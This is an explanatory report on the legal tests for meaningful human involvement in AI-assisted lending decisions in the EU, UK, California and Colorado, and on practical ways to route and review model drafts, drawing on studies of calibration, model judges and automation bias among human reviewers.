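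Under Article 22D, the government can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. UK lenders should therefore bear in mind that ministers can tighten or loosen the present test without a new Act.

### California's three-part test

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which regulators and lawyers call ADMT, apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's part to count as human involvement, that person must:

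- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions must be met. A senior manager who signs without reading the file does not meet the second, and a diligent junior employee who cannot depart from the recommendation does not meet the third.

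A business that fails the test must notify people before it uses the technology on them and offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer. If they ask afterwards, it must also explain how the technology processed their information. The notice must cover the type of output and how the business uses it to make the decision. myctrl.tools' *7220(c)(5)(B)* reproduces this clause, including its example that the notice may describe the role of staff who take part in the decision but fall short of "human involvement". A lender that followed the example would in effect tell applicants that an officer looks at the recommendation but doesn't analyse the file.

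The reviewer on appeal has to meet a standard much like the original test. According to myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and other relevant information, consider whatever the applicant submits, and have authority to change the decision. The lender may therefore be tempted to skip careful review at the start and do it only on appeal. If it refuses 600 applicants a week and one in twenty of them appeals, it has 30 careful reviews to do instead of 2,000, but the other 570 refused applicants get no careful review.

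Many lenders may not have to make this choice. The rules fall under California's privacy law, which covers only businesses above thresholds such as annual revenue of about $28 million. The law also exempts personal information that financial firms collect under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That exemption probably covers much of an ordinary household loan file. Lending is on California's list of significant decisions, but a lender should check which of its data the rules cover.

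### Colorado's presumption of influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Byte Back (2026) describes it as a narrower framework built around transparency and disclosure.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as lending, employment and housing. An output meets this test if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The Act excludes clerical uses and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, provided they generate no recommendation, score or other inference that influences the outcome. The lender's model might therefore fall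 outside the Act if it stopped giving the recommendation, although a summary that calls an applicant a dependable payer could bring it back under the Act.

The Act treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance law on algorithms. It also largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions.

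The statute left the attorney general to specify what "materially influence" means in practice, and the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), written for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, the state presumes that an output materially influenced the decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviewed it before or during decision-making. At the lender, the presumption applies as soon as the officer opens the draft.

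The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about how the person decided. The rules recognise evidence that the decision maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the deployer made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps show human involvement. This is reasonable for a single case, because an officer who approves a loan against the model's advice has plainly not followed it. But making such decisions a target for a whole department would be harmful, because it would reward officers for overriding correct drafts.

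Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else, the employer has no rebuttal. Both processes could lead to the same hire, so only evidence of how the manager decided would distinguish them.

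### What business and consumer groups objected to

The adopted rules differ from the earlier drafts. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) opened a consultation in August on two alternative standards for material influence. By October the department had chosen one and published an interim draft, which presumed influence when the decision maker had reviewed an output about the person and the output was "consistent with the outcome".

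Crenshaw (2026) criticised that trigger in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Crenshaw argued that a test based on agreement confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, and that it penalises accurate tools. In Crenshaw's view, the test also weakens the incentive to pay for human review, because the review does not stop the presumption from arising.

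Crenshaw is right about agreement, for the same reason that a 95% agreement rate cannot separate careful officers from careless ones. But if outcomes cannot show whether the reviewer thought independently, somebody has to look at how the reviewer worked, and only the deployer has that evidence. The adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, has no condition about agreement and lists disagreement among the evidence for rebuttal. That meets the complaint about correlation, but it may also widen the presumption, which now seems to arise even when the officer departs from the draft.

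Other business groups wanted a higher threshold from the start. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained in July that Colorado's threshold was significantly lower than California's, which exempts decisions with proper human involvement. SIFMA's *Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* asked the department, on behalf of securities firms, to read a human-involvement standard into "materially influence". It also asked the department to accept that software which sorts cases for human review does not materially influence the decision. That second request is hard to accept in general, because software that selects which files get a careful look can strongly affect who gets a loan, even if a person decides every case it passes on.

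Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also objected to the tight timetable and to possible conflicts with existing law. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and pointed out that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs.

Consumer groups thought the rules were too easy to get around. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and two allied groups asked the department in July to close loopholes in the statute. At an October hearing on the draft rules, EPIC testified that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

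A deployer that concludes it can rebut the presumption will treat its tool as outside the Act, so it will send no notice and offer no review. The applicant may never learn that a model was involved, and so would have no reason to complain to the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the law. The presumption helps the attorney general once an investigation has begun, but it does much less for an applicant who doesn't know a model was used.

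### Colorado's second review, on request

If the Act covers an adverse decision, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, to the extent commercially reasonable. This review happens after the decision and is separate from anything the officer did before signing.

The Act's definition requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the relevant primary evidence that is available, and does not default to the system's output. Crenshaw told the department that the statute requires only the training and the authority. At the lender, the primary evidence would be the bank statements and proof of income, not the model's summary of them.

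The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of inputs and the "principal factors" that generated it. Identifying the principal factors is a problem for the lender, because the reasons its model gives may not faithfully explain the recommendation. The Act requires the developer to supply instructions for human review and the information the deployer needs for its disclosures, but the developer may not have a faithful explanation to supply. A lender could argue that "sufficient information" means a general account of the factors the model uses, but the attorney general might disagree.

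Staney gives the deadlines in the adopted rules. The deployer must:

- send a disclosure within 30 days of the adverse decision, explaining the part the tool played (what it has to state about reasons is a separate matter);
- answer a request for more information within 15 days;
- confirm a request for human review within 10 days;
- complete the review within 45 days.

AI "may not assist" in the review. The reviewer can presumably still read the original draft, since the Act calls for the reviewer to understand it, but cannot have a model summarise the file again or check the reasoning. A lender whose officers have worked from summaries for two years will need to keep some people who can assess a file without AI.

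### Whether anyone can enforce Colorado's rules

Colorado's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order has put its enforcement on hold. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, traces the hold to a suit that the AI company xAI filed in April against the predecessor law. Staney reported on 3 December that the hold will last until two weeks after the judge's decision, and that Colorado's AI rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

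Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act. A firm normally gets 60 days to correct a fixable violation, but the attorney general need not offer this to a firm that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The arrangement expires in 2030. The department has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that the statement does not bind the department and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

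For a lender in Colorado, the legal risk in early 2027 therefore looks low. Waiting to start keeping records would still be a mistake, because nobody can reconstruct in 2028 how long an officer spent on a file in January 2027 or what the officer opened. The Act requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after each decision. The state's discrimination law also applies throughout, and compliance with the Act is not a defense to a claim under that law.

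### One officer, two minutes

Suppose a loan officer opens a file and first reads the model's recommendation to refuse the loan because the applicant's income is unstable. The officer finds the summary convincing and signs after two minutes without opening the bank statements. The officer is trained and formally has full authority to approve the loan.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, this loan decision is probably solely automated. The article sets no minimum review time, and two minutes can be enough for some files. For example, if the lender publishes a minimum income and the officer opens the payslip and sees a lower figure, the officer has checked the deciding fact. But the ground here is "unstable income", which nobody can verify without looking at several months of statements. The lender would have to show that the officer's involvement was more than symbolic, and its only evidence is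 a signature. If it can't, it would need one of the article's three exceptions. A lender that assumed the signature was enough has probably not prepared for any of them.

The result in the UK is likely to be the same. The profiling makes the lender's position worse, because the draft contains an evaluation of the applicant's economic reliability and the officer added none. The lender may still make decisions this way if it provides the Article 22C safeguards. If the recommendation drew on a payment to a clinic or a union, the lender must also satisfy Article 22B.

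The result is clearest under California's test. The officer meets the first and third conditions, knowing how to read the output and having the authority to change the decision, but fails the second because they analysed nothing except the output. If the rules cover the lender's data, the lender must give applicants the notice, the explanation on request, and an opt-out or an appeal.

In Colorado, the presumption applies because the officer saw the recommendation, and the lender has almost nothing to rebut it with. The officer reviewed no substantial information apart from the output, and two minutes is probably less than the time reasonably necessary to judge whether someone's income is stable. The applicant should receive a disclosure within 30 days and can ask for a human review.

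Now suppose the officer spends twenty minutes on the file, works through six months of statements and comes to the same conclusion. The decision probably falls outside the European, British and Californian rules. In Colorado the presumption still applies, and to rebut it the lender would need good evidence for every refusal. A single rushed review would put the lender in breach. It is probably cheaper to send the disclosure and offer the review to everyone it refuses, particularly as federal law already requires US lenders to send them a notice.

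None of the four tests, as worded, forbids the officer from reading the recommendation first. But doing so makes independence harder to prove, because an officer who already knows the model's answer may search the statements for support for it. A note of the officer's own view, written before the officer opened the draft, would be much better evidence than a later claim that the officer would have refused the loan anyway.

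## Choosing which outputs a person checks

An officer who reads a file carefully has less time for the next one, so a lender has to decide which drafts its officers read and how long they spend on each. There are four common arrangements:

- *Full review.* An officer checks every draft before it takes effect.
- *Random sampling.* An officer checks drafts picked by chance, usually after the lender has used them.
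- *Triggered review.* An officer checks the drafts that a rule or a score marks as risky or uncertain, and the others go through.
- *Automatic checks first.* Software tests every draft, and officers handle the ones that fail.

The table compares these methods under the following assumptions. The model writes 2,000 drafts a week, of which 80 (4%) are wrong in a way that could change the decision. Officers take six minutes a file, catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they read, and never introduce errors into a correct draft. In triggered review, the trigger marks 900 drafts, which contain three quarters of the errors. In automatic checks, the software flags 80% of the wrong drafts and 10% of the rest.

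| Arrangement | Drafts officers read | Hours a week | Errors caught | Errors left | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 2,000 | 200 | 56 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Random 10% sample | 200 | 20 | 6 | 74 | 3.7% |
| Triggered review | 900 | 90 | 42 | 38 | 1.9% |
| Automatic checks first | 256 | 26 | 45 | 35 | 1.8% |

### Reading every draft

Full review leaves the fewest errors of the options in the table, and it works even if nobody can predict where the errors are. It is also the easiest to defend legally, because a draft that becomes a decision without an officer reading it is a solely automated decision.

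The drawback is the 200 hours, a week's work for five full-time officers. If the lender has only 90 hours, officers can spend 2.7 minutes on each of the 2,000 files instead of six, and would probably catch far fewer than 70% of the errors. The lender could instead give 900 files the full six minutes and leave the rest unread.

The better choice depends on how far the detection rate falls when officers hurry. If the lender picks the 900 files at random, its officers catch about 25 errors, so a rushed review of everything does better if it catches at least 32% of the errors. If a trigger puts three quarters of the errors into the 900, the officers catch 42, and the rushed review has to catch at least 53% to do better. A lender can't know which option catches more errors until it has measured its detection rate at 2.7 minutes per file.

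Full review is also monotonous for officers, who read 24 sound drafts for every wrong one. Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* cites psychology studies in which people who monitored for rare events became desensitised and came to rely on the automated answers. In the table's last row, one flagged draft in four is wrong, so officers would at least see errors regularly.

### What a random sample can show

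A 10% sample contains about 8 of the 80 wrong drafts, and officers find about 6 of those 8. Correcting them barely reduces the number of errors, but the sample is a good way to measure quality because every draft has the same chance of selection. A sample of only large loans would reveal little about drafts for smaller loans.

The lender has to correct the measured error rate for the errors that officers miss. Officers find errors in 2.8% of the sample, and dividing by their detection rate of 70% gives the true rate of 4%. A single week's estimate is also imprecise. If officers find errors in six of 200 drafts, the long-run rate at which they find errors could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 6%.

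Now suppose that officers find no errors at all. If a share p of all drafts is wrong, one random draft is correct with probability 1 − p, and n independent drafts are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the lender needs a sample large enough that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were really p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

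For p = 1% this gives 298.1, so the lender needs 299 drafts without an error.

That calculation assumes the officers catch every error. If they catch only 70% of errors, the chance that a random draft is wrong and the officer notices is 0.7p. The equation becomes (1 − 0.7p)^n = 0.05, and for p = 1%, n rises to 427 drafts. At 200 drafts a week, the lender needs a little over two weeks instead of one and a half.

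Vets face the same problem when they test a herd to show that it is free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives formulae that account for tests missing some infected animals. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that certainty would require a perfect test on every animal.

Stricter limits need much larger samples. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper, uses the same formula and finds that a limit of 0.1% takes about 2,995 clean results. At a 70% detection rate, the same limit would take 4,279, which is more than two weeks of the lender's entire output.

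Lonkar also warns against counting related items as independent. Twenty loan files from one broker may all contain the same awkward form, so the lender learns less from checking them than from checking twenty unrelated files. If the model changes partway through the sample, drafts from the old model are no evidence about the new one.

### Rules that send a draft to an officer

The simplest triggers for review are facts about the file. The lender could send an officer every draft that recommends refusal, every loan above a certain amount, and every file with a missing document. Such rules focus review on the cases where a mistake does the most harm, and an auditor can check whether staff followed them. But they are based on errors staff already know about, so a new kind of error can go unnoticed.

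Lonkar gives a rule for when a review is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that a draft is right, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − q)L. With review, the lender pays c and still suffers the errors that its officers miss. If officers catch a share d of the errors, review pays when

1 − q > c / (d × L)

If a review costs $6, a wrong decision costs $500 and officers catch 70% of errors, a draft is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong is above 1.7%. An average draft, with a 4% chance of being wrong, is worth reviewing, but a draft from a category with a 1% error rate is not. The threshold depends heavily on whose losses count, because a wrongly refused mortgage might cost the lender some interest but deprive the applicant of a home.

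When officers can't read every output, other things matter besides the probability of error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by the severity of the error and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the cost of review. The paper tests this score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors, with enough capacity to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, as did ranking by the full score. But the risk ranking left 88% of the errors uncorrected, against 72% for the full score, because it used more reviews on errors that reviewers could not fix with the available evidence.

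A lender should be careful about copying this. The score prioritised answers with wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, and in one run it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. Calling an applicant's income unstable because of one late salary payment is an error of that kind, and it can get the applicant refused. Park and colleagues also gave no credit for rejecting an answer without repairing it, but a loan officer can discard a bad draft and assess the file from scratch.

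### Why confident errors escape

The lender can ask the model to estimate the probability that each draft is right, and have officers read the drafts with low probabilities. This works only if wrong drafts tend to get low probabilities.

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that nine in ten drafts rated 90% are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains why even perfect calibration isn't enough. Since 96% of the drafts are right, the lender's model would be perfectly calibrated if it rated every draft 96%, but officers couldn't use those ratings to find the 80 wrong drafts.

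Calibration varies a great deal. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which is bad for routing because the hard files most need an officer. In one test, a model had to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. Models that reason step by step did better on this test, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models.

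ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 more recent models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random baseline, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest. The best models can therefore give useful confidence figures, at least for short questions, but a lender can't assume that a newer or cheaper version will do the same.

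Another method is to run the file several times and treat agreement among the answers as confidence. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this with three small open models that answered questions about company filings. Wang reran each model eight times on every question it had got wrong and on a random sample of those it had got right, then weighted the results to match the full set. On the main set of questions, 15% to 23% of answers were wrong even when all eight repeats agreed with the original.

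Wang then asked what share of these confident errors a reviewer would see by reading the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful. When answers were selected using signals from the output, such as token probabilities or the model's own true-or-false assessment of its answer, the reviewer would see only 7% to 25% of the confident errors. A random 20% of answers would contain about 20% of them, so some of these signals did worse than chance.

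The model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than its stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence is almost unrelated to that information. A simple classifier that Wang trained on internal activity put 26% to 40% of the confident errors into the 20% of outputs selected for review. A lender can use this method only if it runs the model itself. A classifier trained on one set of financial questions also worked noticeably worse on another. Wang tested only numerical questions and models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, so a much larger model writing loan summaries may behave differently.

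### Learning from past overrides

The lender can also estimate risk from its officers' earlier decisions. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication...*, using the treatment histories of 136 cancer patients. The model decided whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment. It rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its decisions, so the ratings were of little use for choosing which ones to check.

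Oni and colleagues instead grouped similar decisions and counted how often clinicians had overturned the model in each group. The estimated chance of error is

(overturned + 4 × starting estimate) / (reviewed + 4)

so the starting estimate counts for as much as four past cases. Suppose the lender begins with an estimate of 10% for refusals of self-employed applicants on grounds of unstable income. If officers then overturn 6 of the first 20, the estimate rises to 6.4/24, or 27%, and such drafts move up the queue. The errors in the cancer study were concentrated enough for this to work well. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the decisions but only 5% of the errors.

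In simulations, clinicians reviewing patients in random order had to check 82% of them before the share of all patients with an uncorrected error fell to 5%. Ordering patients by the model's stated confidence reduced this to 62%, and the new method reduced it to 45%. These figures assume that clinicians are always right. About three in ten patients started with at least one error, so if clinicians had missed 30% of the errors, even a full review would have left around 9% of patients with an error.

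A method that learns from overrides can also make missed errors harder to find. If officers regularly overlook one kind of error, they rarely overturn drafts that contain it, so the method rates those drafts as safe and sends fewer of them for review. The lender then gets even less evidence about that kind of error. Checking a small random sample of the drafts rated safe can help, provided the checkers work more carefully than the original reviewers.

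### Ordinary code as a first check

A short program can find some errors without a person or a language model. It can compare the income in the draft with the figure on the payslip, or test whether each balance on a bank statement equals the previous balance plus credits minus debits. Lonkar points out that a failed test shows only that the numbers disagree. The model may have misread the statement, or the statement may be wrong. The lender will want an officer to look in either case, since an inconsistent statement could be a forgery.

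Code is much less useful for checking meaning. *Who Fails Where* (2026) compared a language model with people who extracted data from ultrasound reports. The model got 97% of dates and 93% of numbers right, and simple rules could detect most of its mistakes in those fields. It got only 77% of categories and 80% of free-text fields right, and its wrong answers there were well formed, so a format check would pass them. The paper concludes that checking every field equally is unnecessary and inefficient, and recommends mandatory human checks where meaning matters. At the lender, software could verify the salary figures while an officer checks whether "unstable income" describes them fairly.

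Estimates of the time saved can be too optimistic. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of about 7,000 checks a model made on 200 applications needed no human intervention. But that 76% includes every check whose result was either correct or obviously wrong, and somebody has to look at a result to know that it is correct, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on the savings.

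### A second model as a screen

For questions that code can't answer, an organisation can use another language model as a judge, which reads each draft with its file and flags possible errors. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) sets out what determines the workload. If a share e of the drafts is wrong, and the judge flags a share r of the wrong drafts and a share f of the sound ones, people have to read

e × r + (1 − e) × f

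of all drafts. With the assumptions in the table, that is 4% × 80% + 96% × 10% = 12.8%, or 256 drafts a week. Only 64 of these are wrong, so most of the officers' work comes from false alarms. The judge also passes 16 wrong drafts, and no officer sees them. Of the 64 that officers do see, they catch about 45.

Breeden recommends that people write a list of assertions that a compliant output should satisfy, instead of asking the judge whether the output is "ethical". A lender's list might include "every reason for refusal cites a document in the file". The judge checks the output against each assertion, and a person reviews the doubtful cases.

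A model that judges texts consistently may still give unreliable reasons for its verdicts. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this with two simulated personnel tasks, writing performance reviews and career statements. Four models wrote 320 texts from invented employee profiles. The same four models then judged the texts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was under 200 words. Each model assessed every text 90 times, for a total of 115,200 assessments. Shergadwala set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness.

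The judges gave the same verdict across repeated runs more than 99% of the time, but often gave different reasons. On the 200-word limit, the most common reason appeared in only about 19% of runs, because the judges kept giving different word counts. The most common reason appeared in 35% to 83% of runs on questions of style and tone, and in more than 90% when judges had to find specific items in the text, such as named skills.

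A model judge that counts 185 words in one run and 192 in the next reaches the same verdict both times, and the verdict may well be right, but the record would contain a made-up count as evidence of compliance. Shergadwala therefore advises organisations to use code to check every constraint it can verify, and to use model judges only for questions of meaning. The study measured the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

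Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges*, compared model judges with human labels in a study of software that monitors a running system for compliance. The judges were four small models that can run on a laptop. The test had 49 labelled cases on subjects such as data privacy and transparency, each with four yes-or-no questions. Average agreement with the labels over three orderings of the questions ranged from 51.5% to 69.1%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Changing only the order lowered the best judge's agreement on data privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%. In a separate test, the weakest judge gave reasons that matched its scores 93% of the time, so coherent reasons did not indicate a correct verdict.

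With about ten cases for each subject, the margin of error is at least 15 percentage points, and larger models might do much better. The results are still a good reason for a lender to test its judge on drafts that experienced officers have already labelled, and to try the questions in several orders, before it accepts a pass from the judge in place of a person's review.

Dussert also proposes calling in a person whenever several judges disagree, but does not test how well this finds real violations. It would miss any error that all the judges make, because they would agree. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined a similar arrangement, in which a first judge, JEV, passes items on which its confidence is low to a stronger judge, GPT-6. On a standard test, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones, so passing on every item would still have left those 15. The lender has the same problem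 if the drafting and judging models both misread the same kind of payslip.

### Dividing up 90 hours

The lender can combine arrangements. Suppose that 600 of its 2,000 weekly drafts recommend refusal. Software checks all 2,000, and officers spend six minutes reading each recommended refusal, which takes 60 hours. In the remaining 30 hours, officers could read 300 of the 1,400 recommended approvals, taking the 200 that the automatic checks or past overrides mark as most doubtful and 100 drawn at random from the rest.

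Those random files will probably contain few errors, but they are the lender's best chance of noticing a kind of error that its triggers miss. At 100 files a week, the lender needs a little over four weeks to collect the 427 error-free results required to conclude that the error rate among the unflagged approvals is below 1%. During that time, 1,100 approvals a week go through without an officer reading them. In the EU those are solely automated decisions, so before adopting the plan the lender has to establish that an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR covers them.

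## Setting up the review so that errors are caught

The lender planned its 90 hours on the assumption that officers catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they read. The actual share depends on the task, the officers and how the lender organises the review. Reviewers caught most of a model's mistakes in some experiments, but in others they followed wrong advice on cases they could have judged correctly alone.

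### How well people catch a model's errors

Some of the worst figures come from a study of 27 radiologists described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measures how people respond to advice they think comes from a machine. A real product would probably be wrong less often.

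*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors who got the unaltered advice. Only half of the recommendations contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap of 11.6 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from bad advice harming one group and how much came from good advice helping the other.

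In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered each question before they saw the model's answer. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answer and the sources it cited. Comparing their answers before and after shows that they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer in 31 of them (65%).

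Checking documents against fixed requirements may be easier. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave 66 law students real debt cases from Los Angeles in which the debtor had not responded. The students decided whether each case met seven legal requirements, such as having evidence that supported the claimed balance. Some students saw recommendations from an AI assistant, with quotations from the case file. They judged 5.3 percentage points more requirements correctly than the unaided students, took about a quarter less time, and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But they accepted a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

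The benefit depended on the type of defect. In the 18 cases where the collector's final request was inconsistent with its original complaint, aided students caught 94% of the defects and unaided students caught 61%. In the 19 cases with a defect concerning the debtor's address, aided students caught 63% and unaided students caught 68%, a difference of one case. This experiment is probably the closest of these to reading a loan file, since the reviewer has to compare statements with pages of evidence.

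Expert reviewers can also do well when the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. By the researchers' definition of harm, adopting the wrong prediction harmed the pathologist's reading in only 12 of those cases. Pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have got some of those readings wrong on their own.

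### Reviewers and discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included lending decisions. The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants, either alone or with grades from one of two statistical models. The "generic" model took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" model ignored both. The researchers told those given grades which model had produced them, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

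Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who worked alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The generic model also turned choices against Italians. Yet even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and some of their departures from the grades reflected their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove that a lender's officers are removing a model's bias, because officers may override the model for the wrong reasons and still adopt its bias.

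In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters reduced the gender bias in a system's recommendations. On a fairness score where higher is better, the recommendations reached at most 0.699, while the candidates recruiters chose from them reached 0.791. Results were fairest when recruiters combined the recommendations with their own searches for candidates. A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time can't search for others in this way.

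Rejecting good advice is also a problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review that found under-reliance on AI more common than over-reliance. At the lender, an officer who distrusts every draft will introduce errors into some of the 96% of drafts that were right.

Outside experiments, missed errors are easier to count than caught ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing every year. Some came from people without a lawyer, but a lawyer who files one either didn't look up the cases or didn't look closely enough.

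### Whether a person improves on the model

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone have twice combined the results of many experiments on people working with AI. Their first analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences between groups using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

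The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When the same researchers had people classify photographs of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

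The second analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on the small minority of results that also measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work, so individual figures may contain errors.

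The newer analysis also finds better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had tried this with the split decided in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. The new finding is a correlation and may reflect other features of those experiments. It still suggests that the lender should have software extract and compare figures and officers interpret them, which is likely to add more than having officers repeat everything the model did.

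### Why errors get past a reviewer

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. An officer who has just read "unstable income" will notice the one late salary payment in a bank statement and may overlook the five that arrived on time. Anchoring can shift a reviewer's judgement even when they don't fully accept the machine's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical experts who read tissue samples, put clear cases of automation bias at only about 7% and concluded that automation bias was probably not the main bias affecting such decisions.

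Omissions can also be hard to notice in fluent text. An officer can check a wrong salary figure against the payslip, but if the summary leaves out a letter, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Human reviewers of a summary face the same difficulty, because they can't find an omission by checking only the sentences in front of them.

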